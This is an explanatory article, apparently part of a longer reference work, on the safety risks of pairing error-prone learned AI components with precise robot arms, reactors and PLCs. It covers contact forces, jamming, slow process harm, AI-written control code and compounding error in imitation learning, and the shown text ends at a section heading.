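# Safety risks of connecting an unreliable AI decision component to precise actuators in robots and industrial control

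## What is being connected, and why is it a safety question?

Robots and industrial plants run on automatic control. Sensors measure what the machine is doing, a computer works out what it should do next, and motors, valves or heaters carry that out. For most of the history of automation, engineers specified the middle step themselves, as programs, formulas and recorded positions. In a growing number of machines, a decision component now handles that step. It is a learned part, usually a neural network, that chooses the machine's next action based on its training.

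Actuators, the devices that turn commands into physical effects, have been refined for decades and do almost exactly what they are commanded to do. Learned components err far more often. Connecting the two raises a safety question because nothing in a motor or valve distinguishes a good command from a bad one, so a precise actuator carries out both with the same precision.

### An arm beside a worker

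In this example, a robot arm on an assembly bench picks up small parts and pushes each one into a hole in a housing. A neural network chooses the arm's motions using camera images, while a worker loads housings within reach of the tool. The figures below are illustrative round numbers and describe no particular product.

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | 0.05 mm | How closely the tool returns to the same place |
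| Hole clearance | 0.1 mm | How far off-centre the part can be and still go in |
| Camera distance | 1 m | From the lens to the part |
| Stiffness at the tool | 100 N per mm | Force needed to push the tool 1 mm away from its commanded position, about the weight of 10 kg |
| Tool speed | 1 m/s | Fastest travel between pick-up and hole |
| AI decisions | 5 per second | How often the network chooses a new action |
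| Servo loop | 1,000 per second | How often the motor control corrects itself |

Together, the last two rows show that between one AI decision and the next, the motor control corrects itself 200 times and the tool, at full speed, travels 200 mm.

### From sensor to motion and back

The chain starts with measurement. The camera produces an image of the housing, and an encoder in each joint of the arm reports that joint's angle. The system uses these signals to form a state estimate, its best guess of where things are and what they are doing. In an older vision-guided robot, the estimate is an explicit set of coordinates for the hole, which an engineer can print out and check with a ruler. Many learned systems turn images into motions without producing such coordinates, and any estimate of the hole's position is spread across the network's internal numbers.

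The decision component then chooses an action, such as "move the tool to this position". Software converts the position into a target angle for each joint. The low-level controller, a fast conventional loop, makes the actuator follow its command. A thousand times a second, it compares the target angle with the encoder's reading and adjusts the motor current to shrink the difference. The motor turns, the gearbox transmits the motion, and the plant responds. In control engineering, the plant is the physical thing under control, here the arm and its workpiece. The camera then takes another image, and the cycle begins again.

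So the arm has two control loops, one inside the other. The fast inner loop gets its feedback from the joint encoders, while the slow outer loop gets its feedback from the camera. Only the outer loop has any information about the hole. If the network estimates that the hole is 5 mm to the left of its true position, the inner loop's error will stay close to zero as the arm moves to the wrong spot.

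*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a more general framework from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when the model does not match the process. The arm's inner loop has all four for joint angles, but none for the hole or the worker. Leveson also identifies four kinds of control error, and the arm can make all of them. It can take an unsafe action, such as swinging through the place where the worker's forearm is. It can fail to take an action needed for safety, such as stopping. It can release the part a moment too early, or keep pressing after the part has jammed.

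### The kinds of AI component in use

"AI" covers several rather different things at this point in the chain, and their outputs differ in kind.

A language-model planner outputs steps. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that watches video, breaks a task into stages and calls other software, such as a navigation program or a model that moves the arm, to perform each stage. It leaves motor control to that software. A planner's typical mistake is therefore a well-formed instruction given at the wrong time or about the wrong object, such as "insert the part" when the gripper is empty.

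A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's description of one such model, lists the inputs as text, images and the robot's joint readings, and the output as "robot actions as numerical values". According to *Rho* (2026), which presents another such model, these values may be targets for the joints or for the tool, and either absolute positions or changes from the current position. An engineer checking them has to know which, because a value of 20 mm is harmless as a small shift but possibly quite harmful as a height above the table.

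These models are large and therefore slow. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works by Kadam and Parsa (2026), reports about six computations a second for OpenVLA, a widely used open model, on one desktop graphics card, and one to three for the much larger RT-2. The usual remedy is the action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the policy outputs at once. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the machine observes to its next action. The robot may execute the whole chunk, or only the first part of it, before using a new image. During that time the robot is in open loop with respect to the camera, meaning that no new measurement of the hole affects the motion. The inner loop stays closed, so the motion looks just as smooth as it would with new measurements.

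Developers often combine a planner with a vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November 2026. By then the company and its partners had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), one model tracks the workflow while the other moves the arms and hands. Kadam and Parsa distinguish designs like this by what passes between the parts. In some, the planner sends the other model a readable intermediate result, such as a sentence or a path drawn over the image, which an engineer or another program can inspect before anything moves. In others, only internal numbers pass between the parts, or a single network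 does everything.

A reinforcement-learned controller is trained by trial and error, usually in simulation. Training rewards good outcomes and produces a policy that maps observed states to control actions, which can be as low-level as actuator commands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with three learned layers. The top one interprets scenes and sets goals, the middle one outputs joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest outputs actuator commands 1,000 times a second. The company trained the lowest layer entirely in simulation, using human motion data and more than 200,000 parallel environments. That layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Unlike the bench arm, where everything below the neural network is conventional and well understood, a machine like Figure's uses learned components for low-level control, where engineers used to put the code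 they trusted most.

Finally, a setpoint optimiser outputs setpoints, which are the target values for a process, such as a temperature, pressure or flow rate, that a low-level controller must reach and hold. The optimiser moves nothing directly and may act only every few minutes, which leaves more time to catch a mistake but also makes each mistake last longer.

### Accuracy and repeatability

Engineers describe a robot's precision with two numbers, repeatability and accuracy, and the everyday word "precise" can mean either. Boschetti and Sinico (2025), in *A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots*, define repeatability as how precisely the tool returns to a previously taught position, and accuracy as how precisely it moves to a commanded position in a coordinate frame. Industrial arms have very high repeatability but poor accuracy. Manufacturers rarely publish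 the accuracy figure, which can be a few millimetres.

A robot arm can be repeatable without being accurate. The standard repeatability test measures how far the tool's positions spread around their own average, so an arm that lands 3 mm to the right of the target every time scores perfectly. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) followed this test procedure, which is set out in ISO 9283, the international standard for robot performance. The arm visited five points 30 times each while cameras recorded where the tool ended up. Its repeatability was 2.63 mm, compared with around 0.1 mm for commercial collaborative arms.

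Poor accuracy did little harm in traditional factories, because a technician moved the arm to the hole by hand, recorded the joint angles and had the robot return to them. The arm's errors were the same on every visit and cancelled out. A decision component that works out a new position from each image loses this advantage, because it sends the arm to coordinates that nobody has taught it. The installation then depends on the arm's accuracy, which is worse than its repeatability.

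Calibration removes much of the difference. *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues, 2026) attributes the error to links that differ slightly from their nominal dimensions, joints that bend under load, metal that expands with heat, and imperfect gears. On a KUKA KR30 industrial robot, correcting for the dimensions alone left a mean error of 102.3 micrometres, and modelling all four effects reduced it to 26.8. The bench arm's hole allows 100 micrometres, so that reduction could decide whether the average insertion works.

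Both numbers measure the distance between the commanded position and the actual one, so a better arm does not correct a wrong command. If the network commands a position 5 mm away from the hole, a perfectly calibrated arm will arrive within a few hundredths of a millimetre of that wrong position, and it will go there again if the network repeats the mistake.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often a part performs as specified, while safety depends on the harm that could result. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. By that definition, a neural network can't be rated for safety on its own, because the same network could guide a foam gripper in an empty room or a steel tool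 next to someone's hand.

A perfectly reliable part can be unsafe. The arm's motor drive may work to specification for twenty years and still, without malfunctioning, drive the tool into the worker. Leveson's example, which the textbook chapter *Safety* retells, is a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve that lets gas out early makes even a thin-walled tank safe. Dobbe restates Leveson's conclusion that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

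The relief valve also shows how a safe system can contain unreliable parts. Suppose the network misses the hole once in ten tries. If something else in the machine keeps the speed and force low whenever the worker is near, a miss only scratches the housing. Engineers use the term "dangerous failure" only for a failure that can lead to harm, and most of the practical work is turning dangerous failures into merely annoying ones.

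The National Academies committee judged the gap between AI error rates and safety standards "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". It compared an error rate of 5 percent, which it called excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with safety standards under which critical subsystems can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, because ImageNet errors are counted per image, safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation, and image recognition is not the task here. But converting to hourly rates widens the gap. At five decisions a second, the bench arm makes 18,000 decisions an hour. If one in a million were dangerously wrong, the arm would make a dangerous decision about every 56 hours. A network that accurate would be a remarkable achievement, but no factory would let it work beside a person without other safeguards.

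### Random faults and systematic errors

The usual route to high reliability also works badly here because it is suited to random hardware faults rather than systematic errors. A random hardware fault comes from wear or chance damage, such as a wire breaking or a relay contact welding shut. Nobody can predict the moment, but over thousands of units the rate is steady enough to measure. A second, independent copy of the part helps a great deal, since two copies seldom break in the same hour. A systematic error lies in the design, so every copy has it, and it returns whenever the triggering conditions return.

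Most of a learned component's mistakes are systematic, although they look random from outside because the inputs vary and the failures follow no obvious pattern. If glare on a housing shifts the network's estimate of the hole's position by 5 mm, a second copy of the network using the same camera will make the same error, and the two will agree. Some policies generate their actions with some randomness, so two copies would differ slightly, but their outputs would scatter around the same wrong position. *Safety* therefore lists redundancy as a guard against random hardware faults and relies on other measures for the model's errors.

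The established remedy for systematic errors is to specify exactly what the software must do and then check the design against that specification. The National Academies committee found that these techniques do not generally carry over to learned components, which are not built from a specification. Engineers use a network to recognize a hole because nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels count as one. A learned component can also cause harm without any fault in the ordinary sense, when every part works as its makers intended but the situation exceeds what the system can handle.

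### A reactor, and the layers of a plant

The second example is a chemical reactor in which an AI component chooses the temperature setpoint and a conventional controller holds that temperature by adjusting a heater and a cooling valve. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter, so a setpoint that is too high can cause a runaway reaction as well as spoil a batch.

Process plants arrange their equipment in layers, which engineers commonly describe with the Purdue model. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use the model in their joint guidance on AI in industrial control. The right-hand column below applies the model to the reactor.

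| Level | What it contains | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Thermometers, heater, cooling valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The loop that holds the temperature at the setpoint |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, with the operators' screens | Alarms, trends and the field where an operator types the setpoint |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, with stored process data | Records of past batches, from which an optimiser can learn |
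| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders, prices and energy costs |

The guidance places predictive machine-learning models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Its examples at levels 2 and 3 mostly give early warning of equipment trouble or recommend an action to an operator, who then decides. If an optimiser writes its setpoint directly into level 1, the operator no longer makes that decision, and the controller will hold a wrong temperature as steadily as a right one. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. It is harder to judge cases that don't look like safety decisions. Choosing a reactor's temperature, for example, looks like a decision about yield and energy, but a wrong choice can make the reactor unsafe.

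## What does a precise machine do with a wrong command?

A low-level controller executes a mistaken command the same way as a correct one until the machine meets an obstacle or a limit. The severity of the harm depends on what is wrong with the command and what the machine is touching at the time.

### Six kinds of wrong decision

| What is wrong | Example | What the low-level controller registers |
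|---|---|---|
| Goal | The optimiser heats the reactor for more yield when the operators want the batch held for testing | Nothing unusual |
| Object | The arm picks up the worker's screwdriver instead of a part | A slightly different motor current, because the weight differs |
| Coordinate frame or unit | The optimiser means 150 °F (66 °C) and the controller reads 150 °C | Nothing unusual, unless 150 °C is outside the permitted range |
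| Magnitude | The arm pushes a part 5 mm too deep | Nothing until contact, then a position error and a rising motor current |
| Timing | The gripper opens half a second early | Nothing unusual |
| Order | The arm lifts before the gripper has closed on the part | Nothing unusual |

A typical low-level controller raises a fault when a target lies outside a joint's range or when the joint lags too far behind its target. Errors of goal, timing and order pass both checks because each command is ordinary on its own. A large unit error, such as confusing metres with millimetres, puts the target far outside the arm's reach, so the controller rejects it, but an error of 5 mm passes. An error of magnitude eventually shows up as a position error, but by then the tool is already pressing on something.

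Research on robot planners uses similar categories. *Guardian* (2025), a study of failure detection, includes wrong objects, wrong placements, wrong order and missing steps among its planning failures. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) also has a label for planners that fail to stop. A vaguely specified step may be the hardest of these failures to recover from. *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics* (2024) points out that when a planner leaves out a detail, the robot appears to have carried out the step correctly. If the command to put a part in the housing doesn't specify which way up, the bench arm can follow it precisely and still ruin the assembly.

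Other planning mistakes show up immediately, at least in simulation. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, found that most of the immediate failures came from failing to track physical limits, as when a plan calls for grabbing an egg with a hand that already holds a bowl. A simulator can reject that step, but a real gripper might open to carry it out and drop the bowl.

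### From error to force

In free air, a small position error means that the tool stops in the wrong place. In contact it becomes a force. Suppose the network's estimate puts the bottom of the hole 1 mm lower than it really is. The part reaches the bottom, the inner loop still measures 1 mm to go, and the motors keep pushing. For a position-controlled arm, the contact force is roughly

force = stiffness × position error.

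The bench arm has a stiffness of 100 N per mm, so a position error of 1 mm produces a force of about 100 N, and an error of 5 mm produces about 500 N, the weight of 50 kg. The force keeps rising with the error until the motors reach their limit or something bends.

The formula assumes that the housing does not move. If the housing sits on a rubber mat that also gives way by 1 mm per 100 N, the arm and the mat share the 1 mm error and the force is 50 N. Stiffness also helps make an arm precise, because a stiff arm holds its position when something pushes on it. Buying a stiffer arm to improve precision therefore increases the force that each millimetre of AI error produces.

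Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, tested wrong commands on a humanoid robot that lifted a 1 kg box by squeezing it between its palms. They deliberately set each palm's target between 7.5 and 17.5 cm inside the box. Under ordinary position control, the contact force in simulation rose as the target got deeper. At 17.5 cm, the real arms vibrated strongly and failed to lift the box. That robot had soft joints; on an arm as stiff as the one on the bench, errors of that size would drive the motors to their limits almost immediately.

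The researchers then added a learned "reflex" layer between the commands and the joint controllers. The layer moved the joint targets back towards the surface of the box, which kept the simulated force at or below 2 N. With this layer, the real robot lifted the box at every depth.

### Softer arms and what they give up

The standard alternative to stiff position control dates from 1985. Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, started from a physical constraint: in any one direction, a machine can impose a position or a force on its surroundings, but not both. A controller that dictates position leaves the force to whatever the tool touches. Hogan proposed that the controller should instead set the relation between motion and force, which engineers call mechanical impedance. In its simplest form, the tool behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to the commanded position:

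F = K(x_c − x) − Bv

Here x_c is the commanded position, x the actual position, v the tool's velocity, K the spring's stiffness and B the damping. Engineers choose K and B in software. With K at 2 N per mm, a 5 mm error produces 10 N instead of 500 N.

Hogan assumed a planner that issues commands without correcting them during the movement. A learned policy does the same partway through an action chunk, so the stiffness matters most when the AI component is not using new observations.

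Compliance, the tendency to give way under load, reduces precision. If a cable drags on the wrist with 4 N, the soft arm ends up 2 mm off target and the stiff one 0.04 mm, while the hole allows 0.1 mm. Some jobs also can't be done without stiffness. *Impedance and Interaction Control* (Hogan and Buerger, 2005) gives the example of pushing on a surface with a rigid stick: a slight tilt tends to tip it over, and the stiffness needed to hold it upright increases with the pushing force. Screwdrivers and power drills pose the same problem. In simulations of a tool following an uneven surface, Nguyen and colleagues varied the stiffness of two conventional controllers from a quarter of the normal value to double. Raising the stiffness improved accuracy in free air but increased the contact load, and lowering it did the opposite.

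Hogan proposed changing the impedance from one phase of a task to the next. Most current vision-language-action models can't do this. According to *CompVLA* (2026), they typically predict motion and treat the controller as an external component, so an engineer sets the arm's stiffness in advance. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) has a second AI model set the stiffness and damping based on images and text, and uses measured forces to keep the result within force thresholds. In its tests, the modified models succeeded more often and produced fewer excessive forces than the unmodified ones. However, the second model can also set the stiffness or damping incorrectly, which is presumably why the method includes force thresholds.

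### Why parts jam

A tool can find the hole and still fail to insert the part. *SI-Diff* (2026) notes that position control alone is insufficient when the clearance is about as small as the robot's precision. Daniel Whitney published the classic analysis of these failures in 1982. His MIT lecture notes, *Rigid Part Mating* (2004), distinguish two failures that occur when a tilted part touches the hole at two points.

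Jamming happens when the push points in the wrong direction. The sideways part of the push presses the part against the wall and creates friction, and the forward part is too weak to overcome it. In a simplified case with contact on one wall and no tilting torque, the part slides only if

forward force > μ × sideways force,

where μ is the coefficient of friction. Take μ as 0.3. If the arm's target is 1 mm to one side of the hole's centre, and the wall stops the part almost at once, the stiff arm presses sideways with nearly 100 N. The forward push must then exceed about 30 N before the part moves at all.

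Wedging is worse, because friction at the two contact points squeezes the part and no amount of pushing will drive it in. It can happen when the part's tilt, in radians, is greater than c/μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction and c is the difference between the two diameters divided by the diameter of the hole. For a 10 mm hole and a part 0.2 mm narrower, the bench arm's clearance, c is 0.02 and the critical tilt is about 3.8 degrees. If the part is only 0.02 mm narrower, the critical tilt falls to about 0.4 degrees. A position controller responds to a wedged part by pushing harder, which does not help.

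Whitney's advice for such fine movements is to expect errors and make the assembly work anyway. He calculated that an arm approaching at about 250 mm/s and correcting a 1.3 mm error as it slides into the hole would need to respond at around 50 Hz, and concluded that no arm with a practical reach can do so. The bench arm's network makes only five decisions a second. Engineers solved this in the 1970s with a springy wrist called a remote centre compliance, which lets the part shift sideways without tilting when the hole's edge pushes on it. *Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly* explains that the same contact can reduce the misalignment or increase it, depending on the direction in which the arm yields.

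Learned policies can now do some of this work. Nguyen and colleagues trained policies to slide a 12 mm peg over a surface until it caught the edge of a hole, then gave them a false position for the hole. With a clearance of 0.1 mm and a 5 mm error, a policy using conventional position control succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, and one using the reflex layer succeeded in 48. With a clearance of 0.02 mm, the figures were 0 and 18. In 285 of the 294 failed attempts they analyzed, the peg entered the hole and then jammed.

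Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, introduced errors of up to 3 mm when inserting a hexagonal peg with 0.02 mm of clearance. Adding fingertip force sensing raised successes from 31 to 38 out of 45 and lowered the average peak force from 3.08 to 2.65 N. Both teams' robots could recover from errors many times larger than the clearance because they were compliant and had learned to search by contact. A stiff arm that goes only where the network sends it would press the part into the face of the housing.

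### From error to distance and energy

Delays in detecting a hazard make the tool travel further before it stops. At full speed, the bench arm's tool covers 200 mm between decisions. If a worker's hand enters the path just after the camera takes an image, the camera won't capture the hand until the next image, 200 milliseconds later. If the network then needs another 200 milliseconds to compute, the tool has covered 400 mm before the network issues a stop command. Braking at 5 m/s² adds 100 mm, for a total of 500 mm. The distance is greater if the policy executes a longer action chunk before using a new image.

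The moving arm also carries kinetic energy, equal to half its mass times the square of its speed. With 20 kg moving at 1 m/s, that is 10 J, about the energy of a 1 kg weight dropped from one metre. If the tool hits a fixed post that bends 1 mm per 100 N, the post bends 14 mm as it absorbs the 10 J, and the force peaks at about 1,400 N. That is nearly three times the force from a 5 mm position error and far above the limits for contact with people. Halving the speed halves the peak force and cuts the energy to a quarter.

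Impedance control helps less with impacts than with steady pushing. It can soften the motors' push, but in the first few milliseconds of a collision most of the force comes from the arm's mass.

### Slow harm in a process plant

In the reactor, harm builds up over minutes or hours. Suppose the right temperature is 80 °C and the optimiser sets it to 100 °C. The controller warms the reactor by a degree a minute and then holds it at 100 °C. On the operator's screen, the measured temperature matches the setpoint. An alarm that compares the two will stay silent, and only one with a fixed upper limit below 100 °C would sound.

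Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C, so this one could give off heat four times as fast at 100 °C as at 80 °C. With cooling water at 20 °C, the temperature difference that drives the cooling grows by only a third, from 60 to 80 degrees. If the reaction gives off more heat than the cooling can remove with its valve fully open, the temperature climbs whatever the setpoint is. The low-level controller detects a large error only at that point, when it has no more cooling to apply. Returning the setpoint to 80 °C no longer helps, although it would have worked half an hour earlier.

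Some steps cannot be undone. Cooling a cured resin will not make it liquid again, and a catalyst is very hard to remove once it has dissolved in the batch. Whether a mistake can be reversed matters more than its size. A reactor can often run 5 degrees too hot for ten minutes without harm, but adding the catalyst before the cooling is on may ruin the batch or start a runaway reaction. Process plants run slowly enough to give people time to catch a mistake, but this helps only if they catch it before the irreversible step.

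### When AI writes the control program

Language models also write the programs that run machines. Much of industry uses programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeat a short cycle, called a scan, of reading the sensors, running the program and setting the outputs. A mistake in the program is a systematic error in the conventional layer that engineers usually trust to carry out the AI's commands correctly.

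Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across four ways of generating the code, 84 percent of attempts produced a program that compiled, meaning that it was valid code a machine could run, but only 72 percent produced one that behaved correctly. A reviewer then sorted 157 cases in which the program ran but gave wrong outputs:

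| Error type | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Updating the outputs wrongly | 27% |
| Arithmetic or boundary values | 22% |
| Timing, or calling parts of the program in the wrong order | 16% |
| Resets and priorities between commands | 10% |
| Losing or overwriting stored values | 9% |
| Detecting when a signal switches on or off | 8% |
| Starting values | 6% |
| Numerical precision | 2% |

Some of these errors are brief. In one task, the program had to shift four on/off values by one place. GPT-4o's version copied the new value into all four places, and the outputs stayed wrong for two scans until a reset corrected them. If those values had been holding valves open, three valves would have received a false command to close. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 failures.

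*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected AI-written programs to a simulated plant, so that each output changed what the sensors measured next. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of easy cases but 25 percent of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Its programs broke a safety rule in 65 percent of hard motion-control runs and 32 percent of hard material-handling runs. The models could not test or revise their programs, and the simulated plant has not been compared with a real one, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a carefully tested program would fail.

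In one failure, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece. In another, the program holds the workpiece until it gets a signal that the receiver has it, so it waits forever. This program passed an automated check because the AI had also written the check and misread the signal the same way both times.

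There is less evidence on machine tools, and it is older. These machines run on G-code, a list of moves and settings for cutting metal and other materials. *GLLM* (2025) presents a system that turns plain-language instructions into G-code and corrects its own output. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 wrote more correct tool paths than GPT-3.5 but could handle only simple operations such as drilling. Both models are now far out of date.

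One hazard of G-code doesn't depend on the model. The command "X10" means 10 mm if the machine is set to millimetres and 254 mm if it is set to inches, and the machine keeps that setting until something changes it. A program that leaves out the unit may run correctly on one machine and drive the cutter into a clamp on the next. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) proposes checking the code together with the machine's display, because the program's text does not show the machine's state.

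## Do small errors in an AI controller's actions grow or fade?

A single wrong command can do harm, but a learned policy more often makes errors at every step that are each too small to matter alone. Whether they build up to something dangerous depends on how much of the error carries over from one step to the next.

### The arithmetic of accumulated error

Let e(t) be the distance between where the tool is at step t and where it should be. In the simplest model,

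e(t+1) = r × e(t) + s,

where s is the new error that the policy adds at each step, and r is the factor by which the old error grows or shrinks in the meantime. Suppose the tool starts exactly on its path and the policy adds 0.1 mm per step, always in the same direction.

| r | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 mm | 1 mm | Stays at 1 mm |
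| 1 | 1 mm | 5 mm | Rises by 0.1 mm per step |
| 1.1 | 1.6 mm | 116 mm | Grows by a little over 10% per step |

The bench arm makes five decisions a second, so 50 steps take ten seconds. After two seconds the three cases still look much alike, so they would be hard to distinguish in a short trial.

When r is below 1, the error settles at s/(1 − r), which can still be too large. For example, an error of 1 mm is ten times the clearance of the bench arm's hole and produces a contact force of about 100 N.

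Halving s halves every error in the table. But when r is 1.1, the error grows back to its original size in about seven steps, or a second and a half, so a more accurate network adds very little time on a machine where errors grow.

The value of r depends on the plant and the policy together. If the plant alone turns an error e into a × e, and the policy responds by moving the tool by k × e, then r = a + k. Suppose the commands are shifts from the current position. In free air, a tool that is 1 mm off then stays 1 mm off until something corrects it, so a is 1. A policy that removes a tenth of the error at each step has k = −0.1 and r = 0.9. One that steers a tenth further away has k = 0.1 and r = 1.1. (This assumes that corrections arrive on time and are not too strong, since late or excessive ones can also make an error grow.)

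### Why a learned policy may steer the wrong way

Many robot policies learn by behaviour cloning. A person guides the robot through the task many times while a computer records what the robot observes and what the person does. Training then adjusts a network until it reproduces the person's action for each recorded observation.

A skilled demonstrator rarely lets the tool drift 5 mm off its path, so the recordings contain few examples of how to correct such a drift. When the network's own errors move the tool that far off, the camera image differs from those in the training data and the network has to extrapolate. Its action may reduce the error, leave it unchanged or increase it. The usual measure of training success doesn't show which will happen, because it compares the network with the demonstrator only at states the demonstrator visited.

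Researchers call the result compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that it can grow with the square of the task's length. If a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at the demonstrator's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that each step carries a small chance of a first mistake, after which, in the worst case, the policy keeps making mistakes until the task ends. With 50 steps and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a first mistake at each step, a policy that never recovered would average about 1.25 wrong steps per run, 25 times the 0.05 expected if it always recovered at once.

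*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learned policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any one mistake within a few steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that without this condition, no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. Expert advice helps little after a mistake that can't quickly be undone, such as dropping a part off the bench. DAgger also has a practical drawback on a real machine, because someone has to let an unfinished policy run and make mistakes.

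These results count mistakes, which works when a controller chooses from a short list of actions. A robot's action is usually a continuous quantity. If the demonstrator moved the tool 12.3 mm, a network will almost never output exactly 12.3, so it counts as wrong at every step and the T²ε bound is useless. For a robot, the important quantities are the size of the errors and how fast they grow.

### Exponential growth on a stable machine

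*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies whether small errors grow or fade under conditions that sound favourable. The plant is stable, meaning that the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially even without control. It is also stable when controlled by the expert that the AI imitates, and both the plant and the expert respond smoothly.

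They proved that some tasks of this kind still make errors grow exponentially. Apart from a constant factor, the learner's error in operation is at least 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrations, where H is the number of steps, until the error in operation reaches a ceiling. For 100 steps, which take the bench arm 20 seconds, 1.05^H is about 130. The result covers every learning method that uses only recorded demonstrations and produces a "simple" policy. A simple policy's action depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any randomness in the action is the same in every state.

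The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot tell apart. Each machine's state has two parts, x and y, which should both be zero. The numbers below come from the paper's construction with its free parameter set to 0.4.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x if nobody acts | 1.4x + 0.6y | −0.9x + 0.6y |
| Next y if nobody acts | −0.6x + 0.2y | 0.2y |
| What the expert adds to x | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
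| What the expert adds to y | 0.6x | nothing |

Both machines settle to zero when left alone, and they also settle under the expert's control. On machine A, x would grow by 40 percent a step by itself, but its coupling to y pulls it back.

In this part of the construction, every demonstration starts with x at zero, and the expert keeps it there. The expert therefore adds −0.6y to x on both machines, so the recordings from A and B are identical. A learner that copies this faithfully removes the coupling that was keeping x under control. After that, x depends only on its own previous value, and each step multiplies it by 1.4 + a on machine A and by −0.9 + a on machine B, where a is the learner's own response to x.

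The recordings give no information about the right value of a. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 on machine A, and between −0.1 and 1.9 on machine B. These ranges don't overlap, and with the best compromise, −0.25, x grows by 15 percent per step on either machine.

For x to grow, it must first move away from zero. The full proof therefore adds a second region of starting states, where the expert's action follows a curve that the learner can copy only approximately. The small remaining error enters x, which then starts to grow.

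Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. The plant's own stability damped the effects of random actions, which therefore produced less error than any of the learned policies. During one training run, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in operation rose, so an engineer who watched only the held-out error would have kept the worse policy.

This is a worst case designed to make the learner fail, and it doesn't show how often real robots resemble it. The proof also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the machine responds. A learner that did know could restrict itself to policies that keep the machine stable. Engineers can model an arm moving in free air fairly well, but contact between a tilted part and the edge of a hole is much harder to predict.

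### Ways out, and the unstable plant

A policy that is not "simple" can avoid this problem. Suppose a machine multiplies any error by either 1.2 or −1.2 at each step, and the learner is not told which. Subtracting 1.2 times the error cancels it in the first case and makes it 2.4 times as large in the second. A policy that alternates between subtracting and adding 1.2 times the current error removes it within two steps in either case.

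Tossing a coin at each step also works eventually, but every wrong toss multiplies the error by 2.4. One run in 32 begins with five wrong tosses, which make the error about 80 times as large. Such rare, large errors may be acceptable when performance is judged by an average score, but near a worker they can be worse than frequent small ones.

Practical robot policies already have some of these properties. When a policy executes actions in chunks, the current action depends on an earlier observation. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually refining random noise, can be more random in some states than in others. In the simulation, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain behaviour cloning, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the error further.

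The other way to avoid exponential error growth is to use better data. If the demonstrations scatter widely enough around the expert's usual path, the error bound for plain behaviour cloning rises only in proportion to the number of steps.

Errors are harder to control in an unstable plant, where a disturbance grows unless something corrects it. For such plants, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if a learner only observes the expert's normal operation, its errors can grow by a factor of 2^H over a task of H steps in the worst case, whatever its algorithm or policy. To compensate, the network's error on the demonstrations would have to halve for every extra step. Ruling out this growth requires changing what the demonstrations contain.

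The reactor can be such a plant. Its conventional temperature controller keeps it stable as long as there is spare cooling capacity, and this stability protects an optimiser that only chooses setpoints. A policy trained on recordings of good operators to control the valve directly would lack this protection.

### Using new images less often

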